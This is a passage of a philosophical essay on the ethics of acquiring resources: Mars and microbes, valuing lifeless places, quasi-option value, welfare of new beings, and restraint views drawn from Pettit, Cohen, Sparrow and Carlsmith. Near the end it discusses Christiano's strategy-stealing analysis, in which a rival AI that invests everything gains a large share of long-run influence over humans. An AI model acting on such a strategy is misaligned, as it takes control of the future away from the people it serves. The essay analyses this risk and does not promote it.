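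The philosopher Tony Milligan avoids part of the problem by giving microbial life standing in the aggregate, without assigning rights to each microbe. The bacteria killed by handwashing then don't have to be counted, and the question becomes whether to destroy an entire microbial community or lineage.

Martian life might have arisen independently of life on Earth, in what McKay calls a "second genesis". Such life would be extremely valuable to biologists, and McKay thinks this might justify giving up human settlement of Mars. But Reason's *Does Mars Have Rights?* points out that finding a second genesis on a neighboring planet would suggest that life is common in the universe, which weakens the case for preserving this instance of it. This reply works against an argument from rarity but is less effective if the particular lineage matters, just as a language isn't replaceable merely because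 thousands of others exist.

People who agree that Martian microbes matter still disagree about what to do for them. Nautilus' *The Thorny Ethics of Making Alien Planets Habitable* contrasts the views of the astronomer Carl Sagan and McKay. Sagan thought that people should "do nothing with Mars" if anything lives there. McKay would use technology to change the planet so that its native life could flourish, which would destroy the Mars that Sagan wanted to leave alone.

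Randolph and McKay hoped that life could be a common anchor for all religions and philosophies, because everyone shares it. But their principle calls for expanding the richness and diversity of life as well as protecting it, which is itself a value choice. Someone who loves Mars as a desert would see filling it with imported forests as a loss, and someone who cares only about suffering might see no gain in a greater variety of life.

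### Places where nothing lives

Rolston valued lifeless places for their "formed integrity", roughly the distinctive character that natural processes have given them. He proposed six preliminary rules, under which people should respect places that deserve a proper name because of what they are; exotic extremes; places of historical value; places of active or potential creativity; places of beauty; and places that transform how people see the world.

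Rolston's rules allow considerable exploitation. He would let engineers simulate a nuclear meltdown on the Moon's Mare Imbrium but not in Tycho, a large crater with greater historical interest. He thought meteoroids, lava flows and dust clouds generally lacked enough integrity to deserve particular respect. A place with enough integrity enters the "calculus of tradeoffs", and people need an overriding justification to destroy it.

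The test of proper names is hard to apply because Rolston excludes names that people give for convenience in mapping. Somebody must first judge whether a crater deserves its name, which is the judgement the test was supposed to help with. Rolston also admitted that people are poorly placed to say which parts of the Solar System are worth preserving. He compared choosing preserves in the 1980s to Columbus worrying about where to put America's national parks, though he added that Americans would have a better country if their ancestors had started worrying sooner.

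Other writers extend the protection to whole worlds. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes a conservationist approach in which people have obligations to planets and moons themselves. Its advocates cite the US Wilderness Act and the Antarctic Treaty as evidence that such restraint is feasible, and urge people to act while humanity's effect on the Solar System is still tiny. Lindquist (2022) argues in a doctoral dissertation that places like Mars have moral status because they are irreplaceable and no outside purpose governs them. On this view, terraforming Mars (making it more like Earth) is wrong without sufficiently strong reasons.

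The obvious objection is that a rock has no interests, so nothing can go well or badly for the gorge and the coalition cannot wrong it by blasting it. Rolston himself considered a version of this objection, that asking whether Pluto has value apart from anyone's needs may be like asking whether it is 9 p.m. Eastern Standard Time there. On this view, the question makes sense only in relation to people on Earth.

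He answered that the objection rests on confusing the order in which people discover value with the order in which it arises. People notice their own excitement at a volcano first, but the volcano was active long before anyone was excited by it. He also argued that creativity in nature is the source of everything else that has value. The first part is correct but does not settle the dispute, because a critic can agree that the volcano came first and still deny that it was valuable before anyone cared about it. The second part is controversial because it infers the value of a producer from the value of its product, and the causes of a good thing need not be good in themselves.

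Stoner (2022), in *The Ethics of Terraforming*, tries to make his case without a theory of value. He asks readers to think of a hostile place on Earth that it would be wrong to make green. His example is the white gypsum dunes of White Sands in New Mexico, and he quotes the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, who would regard irrigating Death Valley and planting forests there as a travesty. Anyone who agrees believes that people can treat land wrongly by making it more hospitable. Stoner says he would want the dunes preserved even if he knew he would never return, in reply to the suggestion that people merely want to visit such places.

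His example is persuasive, though neither desert is lifeless, and some people's reluctance to irrigate them may come from concern for the animals and plants adapted to them. It also doesn't show that the dunes would matter if no one cared about them. *Awe and Humility* (2010), which argues for intrinsic value in nature, suggests a different response. It says that an ethics built on features unique to Earth may mislead people about other planets. Nearly every landscape on Earth contains something alive, so people seldom have to decide whether the land matters without its inhabitants, and their moral theories may never have needed an answer.

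Stoner also gives a reason to leave Mars alone that treats it as a resource in the ordinary sense and does not depend on value in nature. The reason is that scientists should not study an object in ways that prevent other legitimate investigations. For example, it would be wrong for one experiment, however good, to use up the whole sample that a NASA probe collected from the asteroid Bennu, because scientists have not yet thought of all the questions it could be used to answer. Terraforming Mars would destroy much of the evidence about the planet's past climate and about any life there.

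The objection to neutrality doesn't depend on proving that rocks have value. Blasting the gorge makes the outcome worse by the standards of Rolston's view, and that matters if a coalition member gives the view even a modest probability. Defenders may answer, perhaps rightly, that the view is too implausible to deserve any weight. But they would then be defending the mine with a moral argument about nature rather than with the claim that mining suits every view.

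### One-eighth of the Solar System

Rolston's rules identify places worth keeping but don't limit how much people may use in total. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) proposes a limit of one-eighth, with the rest off-limits to development. Martin Elvis, an astrophysicist, and Milligan, the philosopher who wrote about the standing of microbes, note that one-eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's estimated reserves.

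Elvis and Milligan assume that people's use of newly extracted material grows by 3.5% a year, doubling about every 20 years. Starting from present levels, use would reach one-eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material in about 400 years, after 20 doublings, or growth by a factor of about a million. Three more doublings would exhaust the material only 60 years later. They argue that people are bad at judging exponential growth and would probably not recognise the danger before those last three doublings.

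The warning time depends on the growth rate. At 2% a year, use doubles every 35 years and grows from one-eighth of the resources to all of them in about 105 years. At 1%, that growth takes about 210 years. If growth stops being exponential, the reason for the principle no longer holds. The principle also applies only to bodies that people could exploit, and its stated purpose is to prevent depletion for future humans, not to protect nature for its own sake.

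After four centuries of expansion, exceeding the one-eighth limit and using the other seven-eighths would sustain a growing economy for only 60 more years. On the linear view, keeping to the limit gives up seven-eighths of the value that people could obtain from the Solar System. That loss is tiny if people remain free to use the roughly 10¹³ stars in Bostrom's estimate, but enormous if a similar limit applies around every star.

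A limit on quantity is also an imperfect way to protect particular places. One-eighth of the exploitable material could include the finest parts of Saturn's rings. According to Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?*, Elvis and Milligan intend the principle to be flexible. Places of great splendour, such as the canyon Valles Marineris on Mars, might always remain off-limits. A large Martian population might use more than an eighth of the planet in exchange for greater protection of the asteroid belt. That exchange makes sense if the aim is to keep enough material in reserve, but Lindquist, who thinks places like Mars are irreplaceable, has a reason to reject it. Milligan described the principle as a "conversation shaper".

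### When keeping options open means waiting

Converting a wild place closes some options for good, even though the best argument for acquiring resources first is that it keeps options open. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that this loss matters even to someone who is neutral about risk and wants only the highest expected value.

Suppose the coalition would gain 6 by converting the gorge now. Its members don't know whether the untouched gorge is worth 10 or 0 in the same units, and the two are equally likely. If they wait, they lose 1 but learn which it is, and can then convert or preserve the gorge.

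| Plan | If the untouched gorge is worth 10 | If it is worth 0 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Preserve for ever | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait, then choose | 10 − 1 = 9 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 7 |

If the members consider only the two permanent choices, they should convert, because 6 is more than 5. But waiting is better than either, because they can then preserve the gorge if it turns out to be valuable and convert it if it doesn't. Economists call the advantage of waiting quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus that of the better immediate commitment. Here it is 7 − 6 = 1.

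The result does not require a strong belief that the gorge is valuable. If p is the probability that it is worth 10, waiting has an expected value of

10p + 6(1 − p) − 1 = 5 + 4p

which is more than 6 whenever p is above 25%. At 30%, preserving the gorge for ever has an expected value of only 3, half what the coalition gets by converting it, and waiting is still the best plan. Waiting also has an advantage over permanent preservation until p reaches about 83%. So the argument recommends a pause, and a member who believes that the gorge should remain wild for ever needs some other argument.

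The OECD's chapter explains that quasi-option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn. If the members will never find out what the gorge is worth, waiting only delays the choice between 6 and 5, and they lose 1 without gaining anything. This worry is serious for moral questions, because people could reflect for ten thousand years and still disagree about whether lifeless rock matters. If the coalition loses 1 for each century it waits, it breaks even after two centuries and should wait only if it expects an answer sooner.

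Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the site. That assumption fails if the coalition can learn what is under the gorge only by digging, in which case a small trial pit may be worth more than leaving the site alone. Moral reflection fits the assumption better, since people can argue about a river's value without damming it. Developing the site may even make that reflection worse, because people who grow up in a mining town may find it hard to imagine why anyone valued the gorge.

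Irreversibility is also a matter of degree, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. It also warns that delay often reduces the benefits of acting and sometimes misses the chance altogether. A felled forest may grow back with a different mix of species, but a blasted gorge will not re-form. A rival may also seize the gorge while the coalition waits. If that would leave the coalition with nothing, waiting remains the best plan only if the chance of a seizure is below one in eight.

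The evidence on how much quasi-option value matters in practice is limited. The OECD's chapter reports a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. A 2008 survey by Corrigan and colleagues about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa suggests a larger effect. The cost of committing immediately instead of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what people would pay on average for the improvements. Only 158 people were surveyed, and the irreversible commitment was to improve the lake, so the value of delay can be a reason to postpone environmental projects as well as mines.

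The Costa Rican result suggests that the timing of the coalition's decision may matter less than how much its members value wild places. But the example does show that keeping options open does not always favour acquisition, since it can be a reason both to claim the gorge and not to dig it up.

### The beings that expansion would add

Acquisition also brings new beings into existence. A mine in the basin would attract a town, whose residents would raise animals for food. Settlers on other planets might bring whole ecosystems, and people with enough computing power might create digital minds. If any of these beings can suffer or enjoy life, whether expansion is good may depend on their welfare.

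Suppose the mining town has 20,000 residents, and each has a life worth 10 units a year and eats 20 chickens a year. If each chicken's life is bad enough to count as −1, the total per resident is 10 − 20 = −10, and the town makes the world worse by 200,000 units a year. If the chickens live well and each life counts as +0.1, the total per resident is +12, and the town makes the world better by 240,000 units a year, even though the residents' own lives are just as good in both cases. A thousandfold expansion on the same pattern multiplies either result by a thousand.

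Wild animals raise the same question, but humans have less control over the answer. A trout may lay a thousand eggs in a season, yet in a stable population only about two of a pair's lifetime offspring survive to breed. If the others suffer before they die, most individuals born have short, bad lives, and an ecosystem that looks beautiful may contain far more misery than pleasure. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng formalized this argument in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), using an evolutionary model in which suffering probably exceeds enjoyment. In 2019, Zach Groff and Ng reported an error in the model, and the corrected version does not show which of the two predominates.

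There are other reasons to be cautious about the pessimistic conclusion about wild animals' lives. Many eggs and larvae die before they can feel anything, and a quick death may involve little pain. The few animals that survive may enjoy long periods of feeding, play or rest, though hunger, parasites and cold affect them too. Nobody knows how to add up these good and bad experiences across species, or even which species can suffer.

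People who think that most wild lives are bad have a reason to keep Mars lifeless, a conclusion close to Rolston's, even if they don't share his admiration for Martian landscapes. On Earth, they may disagree with him, since they might welcome replacing a meadow full of insects with a car park. Randolph and McKay's goal of expanding the richness and diversity of life supports bringing life to Mars. A planet full of diverse creatures would satisfy that goal even if most of them had miserable lives, unless people added a concern for welfare. Therefore, neither leaving nature alone nor spreading it is neutral between moral views that give weight to nonhuman interests.

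Digital minds could increase the numbers much further. On Bostrom's assumptions, a computer powered by one star could run about 10²⁵ simulated human minds. If half of its capacity went to simpler minds that each needed a ten-thousandth of the computing, the simpler minds would outnumber the humanlike ones ten thousand to one. On some moral views, whether the simpler minds could feel anything would then matter more than everything that happened to people.

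The optimistic case is that designers could choose what digital minds experience. They could leave out hunger, disease and chronic pain, and create minds that enjoyed their work or lived for pleasures people have never had. Since few people want suffering for its own sake and many would pay something to prevent it, greater wealth and skill might produce far more good lives than bad ones. The same reasoning applies to animals, whose conditions a rich society could afford to improve.

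The pessimistic case depends mostly on neglect. Owners may create digital minds for work and have no financial reason to care how the work feels, as a farmer may have no financial reason to give hens more space. Owners may also fail to realise that the minds they make can suffer, and then copy them by the billion. Good intentions do not help much here, because people don't try to correct a problem they haven't noticed. The critics of space settlement whom Gottlieb mentions expect suffering on an astronomical scale. Someone who gives suffering great weight can regard this as the most important possible outcome without thinking it likely.

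Defenders can reply that acquiring resources does not commit anyone to creating such beings. The coalition could gather energy and materials, and postpone digital minds and new ecosystems until it understands them better. This reply works if the beings are an optional later use of the resources, but not if acquiring the resources depends on them. If the machines that run the mines can suffer, or if chickens are raised to feed the miners, the coalition has acted on an answer to the moral question before reflection begins. Waiting is also more valuable here than with most other resources, because people cannot undo a life of suffering, and they cannot simply switch off minds that they come to think have a right to continue.

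### Guarding a place without changing it

Claiming the basin without converting it answers many of these worries. If the coalition posts guards at the passes and digs nothing, the trout keep their spawning beds, the gorge keeps its shape, and the members can still decide later whether the trout or the gorge matters. The claim may even preserve the basin, since a national park also needs an authority that can keep miners out. Elvis and Milligan's limit would likewise need someone able to enforce it over seven-eighths of the Solar System's exploitable material.

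It is harder to claim Mars without also converting it. Spacecraft can carry microbes from Earth, and *Space Research Ethics* treats contamination as certain once an astronaut walks on the planet. Guards stationed there to protect native life might therefore harm it. McKay proposes making exploration biologically reversible, so that people could remove their contamination if they discovered life. Randolph and McKay think contamination matters little on the exposed surface, where ultraviolet light would kill microbes or leave them dormant in protective containers, but they would require thorough sterilisation of any equipment before it entered a cave or aquifer. Enforcing a claim from orbit, or with a few sterile robots, carries much less risk than building a settlement.

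A few people can guard a gorge, but claiming many planets requires ships, fuel and machines, and the material for these must be extracted somewhere. The coalition could limit the damage by using common asteroids of little scientific or scenic interest, which Rolston's rules would probably allow. A conservationist who thinks every celestial body deserves care would still count this as a loss, though perhaps one worth accepting if it prevents a worse one.

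Claiming resources without converting them also leaves wild animals in whatever condition they were already in. A member has reason to celebrate the guards if she thinks the trout live well, but not if she thinks they mostly suffer. Even then, the guards preserve the chance to help the trout later, if people learn how.

Some objections apply even if the coalition never physically alters what it acquires. Rolston complained that people ask only whether other worlds can belong to them, and never how people belong to those worlds or whether the worlds belong by themselves. A member who agrees may see little difference between fencing off a river for a future mine and fencing it off for future deliberation, because either way the coalition treats the river as its own to dispose of.

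## Views that value restraint and local goods

One villager in the coalition would object to owning the river even if nobody ever dammed it. She holds a restraint view, on which leaving things alone, or taking only enough, is itself part of acting well, whether or not it makes people happier. She thinks people who accumulate more than they need are living badly while they do it, whatever they later do with what they have gathered. The coalition's offer to gather now and practise restraint later therefore doesn't meet her objection.

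Some people value local goods, which belong to a particular place, community, practice or relationship, and which more resources elsewhere cannot replace. For example, residents of a harbour town may want their harbour and festivals to continue. They may not object to wealth as such, but suspect that more of it would destroy the harbour.

### Promoting restraint and honouring it

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value, which means trying to bring about as much of it as possible, from honouring it, which means showing it in one's own conduct even if the world ends up with less of it. He used the term "honouring" in earlier work, including *Consequentialism* (1991), and "instantiating" in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000). The later paper compares two pacifists who care only about non-violence. The one who honours it will not fight under any circumstances,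 while the one who promotes it would fight a war that prevented more violence than it caused. Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War but disagreed about the Second.

Someone who wants to promote restraint can accept the acquire-first strategy. She might make a fortune and spend it on schools that teach 10,000 people to live simply, which greatly increases restraint overall if hers is the only unrestrained life. The villager honours restraint, which means living by it rather than maximising it, and so cannot make that exchange, just as the Quaker cannot enlist.

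Perhaps she could be greedy for a while and restrained afterwards. Pettit notes that a demand to honour a value may apply to a person's life as a whole or, more strictly, to each moment of it. Suppose a man of 40 expects that unless he makes a fortune in the next five years, debts will force him to chase money for the following 20. Only the whole-life demand allows him to spend those five years getting rich. But even that demand gives little support to a coalition that plans to reflect for thousands of years, because the people who gather the resources will be dead long before the restrained part begins.

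Pettit also raises a problem for anyone who honours a value. If the villager thinks it right for her to take only enough, she must think it right for anyone in similar circumstances. To judge an act right is to have a reason to want it done, so she has a reason to want people in general to be restrained. In perverse circumstances, she could best promote that restraint by gathering a fortune herself.

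The villager can avoid this conclusion by treating "right" as people already treat "prudent". A shopkeeper can agree that it would be prudent for her competitor to save money without having any reason to want him to. Pettit thinks the villager can take this position, but that it has a serious drawback, because her judgement that she ought to refuse the fortune then gives nobody else a reason to want her to refuse it. That may make her view less credible to someone who is unsure about ethics, but the view still doesn't favour accumulation.

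### Cohen on keeping what exists

G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a conservative bias towards keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with something more valuable. His example is All Souls, the Oxford college where he was a professor. Cohen thought there would be some reason not to replace it with a slightly better college, simply because All Souls is valuable and already exists.

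Bader's (2013) review of Cohen's essays, *Finding Oneself in the Other*, sets out three grounds for this bias. A thing can matter as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value it contains, and it can matter because of its relationship to someone. People should also accept some things as given instead of treating them as material to shape.

The first ground took up most of Cohen's essay, and Bader puts it into a formula. If x is the value of an existing thing, y is the value of its possible replacement, and Δ(x) is the extra weight that x has because it exists, people should replace it only if

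y − x > Δ(x)

Suppose the villagers' old harbour is worth 10 and its extra weight, Δ, is 3. They should refuse a new port worth 12, since they would gain only 2, but accept one worth 14. The bias therefore protects the harbour against small improvements but not large ones. The amount of protection depends on Δ, and Cohen would not say how large Δ should be. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, a blog post about a draft of the essay, Harry (2007) quotes Cohen's warning not to expect an answer and partly disagrees with him about it.

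Bader argues that the formula has strange results. If the villagers mistakenly build the port worth 12, it gains an extra weight of its own because it now exists. If that weight is also 3, they should not replace it with the port worth 14, even though they should have built that one in the first place. He suspects that Cohen went wrong by adding value to existing things, and suggests saying instead that existing things have a status people must respect.

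The formula counts especially against a plan to convert now and conserve later. Suppose the villagers build the port believing it to be worth 14, and reflection then shows that it is worth only 9. Restoring the harbour would gain them 1, which is less than the port's extra weight of 3, so by the formula they should keep the port. According to Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Cohen accepted that his view favours keeping a newly made thing over restoring an old one, but considered this a shortcoming. Jacob Nebel, whom Quigley discusses, thinks it is a serious one. If someone had just destroyed All Souls for a barely better college, and Cohen could bring it back by pressing a button, a conservative should surely want him to press it.

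Quigley's solution is to base the bias on people's attachments. People grow attached to the things that make up their lives, even things of no great value, and losing them hurts. After a loss, the attachment fades slowly, and the reason to restore the thing fades with it. This gives the villagers time to change their minds about the port, but probably decades rather than millennia, and in that time their children will have grown attached to it.

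Cohen's third ground is more relevant to acquisition itself. He called an "attitude of universal mastery over everything" repugnant and, at the limit, insane. Quigley connects this to contentment, arguing that people who would exchange their spouse at any moment for someone slightly better will not have much of a marriage, even if each exchange is an improvement. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, likewise recommends looking for what is good in the world as it is before working out how to improve it. He also holds that economic justice requires people to have enough, not equal amounts.

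Neither writer rejects all striving. But someone who sees every valley as a possible source of steel has adopted the attitude that Cohen criticised, even before anyone digs a mine. That attitude may also be hard to give up, because contentment is a settled disposition, and people who have spent decades practising the opposite cannot simply decide to be content.

### Sparrow on the character of terraformers

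The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion by asking what sort of people would transform a planet. In *The Ethics of Terraforming*, a 1999 article quoted in Reason, he called such projects "arrogant vandalism" and said they showed two serious defects of character, aesthetic insensitivity and hubris. He restated the argument for a general audience in *The Argument Against Terraforming Mars* (Nautilus, 2017).

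Sparrow starts from virtue ethics, which judges actions partly by whether a good person would perform them. Mars has the tallest known volcano on any planet and a canyon system about as long as the United States is wide. Returning liquid water to the surface would destroy much of this landscape. Sparrow argues that someone who saw no tragedy in that would lack a responsiveness to beauty that people also need for art, music and love. This argument is about people's character, so it can succeed even if lifeless places have no value of their own.

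He offers two tests for hubris. One is how far people would fall if they failed, as Icarus fell after flying too close to the sun. The other is how they have treated the home they already have. He argues that it would be arrogant to remake another planet and call it home until people take better care of the Earth.

Reason's *Why We Should Terraform the Galaxy* replies that terraforming might be necessary for self-preservation. This is a good reply to the charge of hubris, since people who remade Mars reluctantly, to avoid extinction, would show a different character from people who gloried in their power. Sparrow can accept much of this, because he says that the spirit in which people explore space matters, and he doesn't rule out colonising other worlds. But then his argument counts more against the pride of those who want to terraform than against terraforming itself.

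The acquire-first strategy is a difficult case for Sparrow because its followers can claim to be humble. They admit that they don't know what the future is for, and they want wiser people to decide. A critic can answer that, despite this modesty about purposes, they are very confident that they should hold everything in the meantime. Sparrow's first test supports the critic, since a coalition that turns out to be corrupt could ruin far more if it controls the Solar System than if it controls one basin.

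Sparrow also says that virtues and vices consist in "a history, or pattern, of actions and feelings". If so, the coalition can't postpone good character until it has finished reflecting. A century of gathering resources would be part of that history, and would help shape the people who then had to decide when to stop.

### Carlsmith on respect and receptivity

In *On green* (2024), Carlsmith describes an outlook he calls "green", which he thinks is missing from much thinking about AI. The name comes from Magic: The Gathering, a card game with five colours. In his version, white stands for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power and red for passion. Green is harder to define, but he associates it with nature, tradition and a willingness to let things be. His example is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea* who lets the rain fall on him when other wizards would use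 magic to keep it off.

Carlsmith finds little of this outlook in effective altruism or rationalism, the two movements he says had paid the most attention to AI risk. He thinks members who try to make sense of the outlook tend to reduce it to something more familiar, such as a warning that people know too little to meddle with nature, a set of moral rules, or advice to accept what one is too weak to change. On the first and last readings, acquiring resources first makes sense, because people who wait and grow stronger may overcome their ignorance and weakness.

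He thinks these readings leave something out, and gives the example of casually cutting down an ancient redwood for lumber. This seems wrong to him, though he can only say that the act seems to lack a kind of respect. His reason isn't that the forest might contain a vaccine, that other people enjoy the tree, or that the animals living there would suffer, and he doesn't believe the tree is conscious.

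He also describes a joy in things that people don't control. Love, conversation, surfing and dancing all depend on someone or something that can surprise people. "What is love if you can design your lover?" he asks. If he is right, greater power can reduce some goods even when the people using it mean well. He hopes that people in a better future could preserve or deepen these goods, and he doubts that such losses would make a utopia worse overall than the present.

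Carlsmith has many reservations about the green outlook. He thinks that people who hold it often have too little ambition for the future and too much reverence for the way things are. He grants that his feeling about the redwood might be a confusion that would not survive reflection. He argues that appeals to nature give no guidance, because felling a tree is as much a part of nature as letting it grow. He gives Cohen's conservatism at most some weight, and thinks that people should often replace a valuable thing with a better one when they can. His best guess is that much of the value of the future lies in more radical changes. He also recounts a story by Yudkowsky in which a sorcerer mocks other wizards for talking about balance whenever they don't want to bother helping the poor.

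The essay is therefore better evidence that people deeply value restraint and receptivity than that these values should outweigh other concerns. It also barely addresses how much a person may take. One reader suggested in a comment that frugality belongs to the same outlook. On this view, a small group could fell one giant redwood to build a village but should not accumulate more than it needs of anything, including knowledge. The villager would accept this view, though perhaps not the limit on knowledge.

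### A village with two billion dollars

Suppose 200 people live in a fishing village with a total income of $3 million a year, or $15,000 each. A donor offers them $2 billion on the condition that they manage it themselves, though they never have to spend any of it. At a 5% return, the fund would earn $100 million a year, about 33 times the village's income.

The defender of the acquire-first strategy would advise them to accept. They could keep fishing, leave the money untouched for 30 years while it grew to about $8.6 billion, and then decide whether they had any use for it.

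But somebody has to look after the fund. If it falls by 1% in a day, the village loses $20 million, nearly seven years' income, and it would be irresponsible to ignore that. People who used to meet about moorings and the festival now meet about bonds. Villagers who understand finance gain influence over those who understand tides, and anyone who wants to marry into the village has to wonder whether the neighbours will think they are after the money.

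How people depend on one another also changes. When a storm destroyed a boat, the neighbours always built another because nobody could afford to buy one. Now everyone knows that the fund could quickly buy a replacement. The neighbours may still build it together, but as a custom they choose to keep. Some of them may prefer this, since a freely chosen custom can be better than one that poverty imposes. Others valued being needed, and they have lost that even though the boat still gets built.

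The villager who believes in taking only enough loses something more directly. Living on $15,000 a year used to mean taking only what she needed. She still eats the same fish and wears the same coat, but she now owns part of a fortune that she has agreed to hold in case she wants it. Outsiders with sick children write to ask for help, and like the village with a full dispensary, she no longer has the excuse of being unable to give it.

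Villagers who simply like fish, quiet evenings and cheap rent can still have all three, with added security. The example also depends on the donor's condition, because a distant trustee could otherwise take over much of the work and worry. But the villagers would still own the money and know that it was there.

The villagers can refuse the offer, or accept it and give the money away later. Refusing protects most of what they value, but it means rejecting the acquire-first strategy. Giving the fund away after 30 years returns them to $15,000 each but does not restore their old way of life. By then a generation will have grown up without needing its neighbours, and the people who remember how to build a boat by hand will be old.

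### Can restraint become a ranking of outcomes?

Defenders can reply that the villager is trying to maximise something too. Her conduct is part of what happens, so a complete description of each outcome can include whether she took more than enough. Someone could then rank the outcomes by her values and say that she aims for the highest-ranked one.

Pettit (2024) supports the first part of this reply in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, where he argues that honouring a value such as respect amounts to promoting one's own delivery of respect. He also points out that an act can have consequences it does not cause. If one promised to go out, breaking the promise is a consequence of staying at home. In the same way, having taken too much can be a consequence of accepting the $2 billion.

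So the ranking exists. To see whether it rises with resources, let R be the villager's resources at the end of her life, where 1 is enough, and let A be 1 if she ever held more than enough and 0 if she didn't. A simple version of her view is

value = min(R, 1) − 0.5A

where min(R, 1) means whichever is smaller, R or 1. The table compares this with a linear view of what she holds at the end.

| What she does | R | A | Restraint view | Linear view |
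|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes more than enough | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gathers 1,000 and keeps it | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Gathers 1,000 and gives away 999 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

On the restraint view, acquiring more resources makes things better for a villager until she has enough, and worse after that. Giving the surplus away does not restore the lost value, because she still took it. The assumption of free disposal, that a surplus can be discarded without loss, therefore fails here. The defender of neutral acquisition has shown that the villager ranks outcomes, but neutrality also requires that acquiring more never leads to an outcome she ranks lower.

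The defender would get a better result from a formula that counts each person's restraint equally. Under that formula, the villager should want money for the schools that teach 10,000 people to live simply. But the formula describes someone who promotes restraint, so it changes her view instead of restating it.

Pettit also argues that it is irrational to settle for a satisfactory amount of something if getting more would be just as easy. This is a strong objection to a person who wants wealth and stops halfway out of habit, but it doesn't apply to the villager, because she doesn't want more than enough.

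A similar rewriting works for local goods. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by how much value they produce, can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. The old harbour might then rank above the new port because fishermen have used it for 400 years. Even a coalition a thousand times richer could not reproduce that history by building better harbours.

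Carlsmith doubts that every view of this kind fits a ranking. Some combinations of principles that people find attractive lead them to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of numbers can represent circular preferences. He allows that clever redescription may remove some of these circles, but says that people who assume it always can have rarely tried. If it can't, the villager might have to give up part of her view or accept that it doesn't work like a sum, and neither would give her a reason to accumulate.

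### Buying land to leave it alone

A stronger reply from defenders is that restraint can require resources. Conservation bodies buy land so that nobody will develop it. Suppose a trust can buy the river valley for $5 million and wardens cost $200,000 a year. At a 4% return, another $5 million would pay the wardens indefinitely, so the trust needs $10 million. Someone who wants the valley to stay as it is therefore has a reason to want that money.

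Cohen's concern for particular valuable things fits this reply well. By Bader's account, Cohen thought that people sometimes have to act to preserve a thing, not just refrain from destroying it. Carlsmith mentions the northern white rhino, of which only two females are left, both under close guard. If left alone, they would soon be lost. Someone who cares about the rhinos can use fences, vehicles, money for wages and possibly an expensive laboratory.

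Even so, the need for money has a limit. Once the trust owns the valley and can pay the wardens, money beyond the first $10 million does nothing more to protect it. The limit rises if other people get richer, since a mining company willing to bid $50 million raises the cost of protecting the valley to about $55 million. People who want only to keep what they have may then need to increase their wealth as fast as those who want to replace it, which puts them at a disadvantage in any long competition.

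Sparrow's argument is also compatible with buying land. A trust that buys one valley because its members find it beautiful shows the sensitivity he thinks terraformers lack. But if the trust tried to buy every valley on Earth so that its board could decide what happened to them, its purchases would begin to look like hubris.

The reply is less satisfying to people who think that some things should be accepted as given. The river still flows past the wardens, but now because a committee allows it to. Carlsmith observes that protecting the rhinos takes a lot of active control, which is in tension with a green outlook that values letting things be. He still seems moved by the people who protect them, and someone with that outlook could reasonably decide that control is less bad than losing what it protects.

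Buying land also does little for local goods that depend on people's needs and habits. The trust could buy the harbour and pay the fishermen to keep fishing. The same boats would go out each morning, but the crews would be working for the trust, and their neighbours would no longer depend on the catch.

The villager might give a little money to the trust if its deed permanently barred anyone from mining, damming or selling the valley. Neither she nor the trustees would then be keeping the valley in case they later wanted it for something else. The coalition could offer her such a deed, but it would then give up the option of deciding later what the valley is for.

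## Restrained views in competition with expanding ones

The coalition can write a permanent ban on mining into a deed, but the ban protects the valley only as long as somebody can enforce it against richer neighbours. A moral view's prospects depend partly on how much its holders control compared with everyone else. So the claim of balance, that acquiring resources doesn't change the views' relative prospects, has to hold over centuries in which some people save everything and others spend, hesitate or stop.

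### Saving and spending

Christiano listed eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, the last of which is that people may care less about the distant future than a rival AI does. Suppose an AI holds 1% of all resources and invests everything, while people hold 99%, invest a tenth of it and spend the rest on their present lives. The AI has then invested 1 and people 9.9, so the AI ends up with 1/10.9, or about 9%, of the influence over the long-run future. If people invested only a hundredth, the amounts would be 1 and 0.99, and the AI would have slightly more than half.

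Christiano described this as a one-time advantage that leaves the basic dynamics unchanged, since whatever people do invest can grow as fast as the AI's share. Wei Dai thought this too glib. If people would wish, on reflection, that they had cared more about the long term, even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value. The size of the loss depends on how much they save. If value is proportional to people's share, a fall from 99% to 91% loses about 8% of what they could have achieved, which is hardly a disaster, but a fall to half would be one.

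One-time spending also creates only a one-time advantage. Suppose two groups start with equal resources and earn 3% a year on them. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a sixth of its earnings each year on festivals and clinics, so it grows at 2.5%.

| Years | Faster group's holdings for each unit the slower group holds | Slower group's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 250 | 3.4 | 23% |
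| 500 | 11.4 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 130 | 0.8% |

Nobody in this example attacks or cheats anyone, and the slower-growing group becomes about 230,000 times richer over 500 years, but its members still lose most of their say in what the future is like. The balance of influence within a coalition could shift in the same way during a long reflection if some members spend and others save, even if everyone starts with an equal share.

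Christiano added that people may have preferences about how they acquire resources, in which case agents without such scruples could gain an advantage. A group that buys only from willing sellers has to pay the herders the $10 million they might accept to leave. A group prepared to evict them and pay $3 million in compensation can take three such basins for $9 million.

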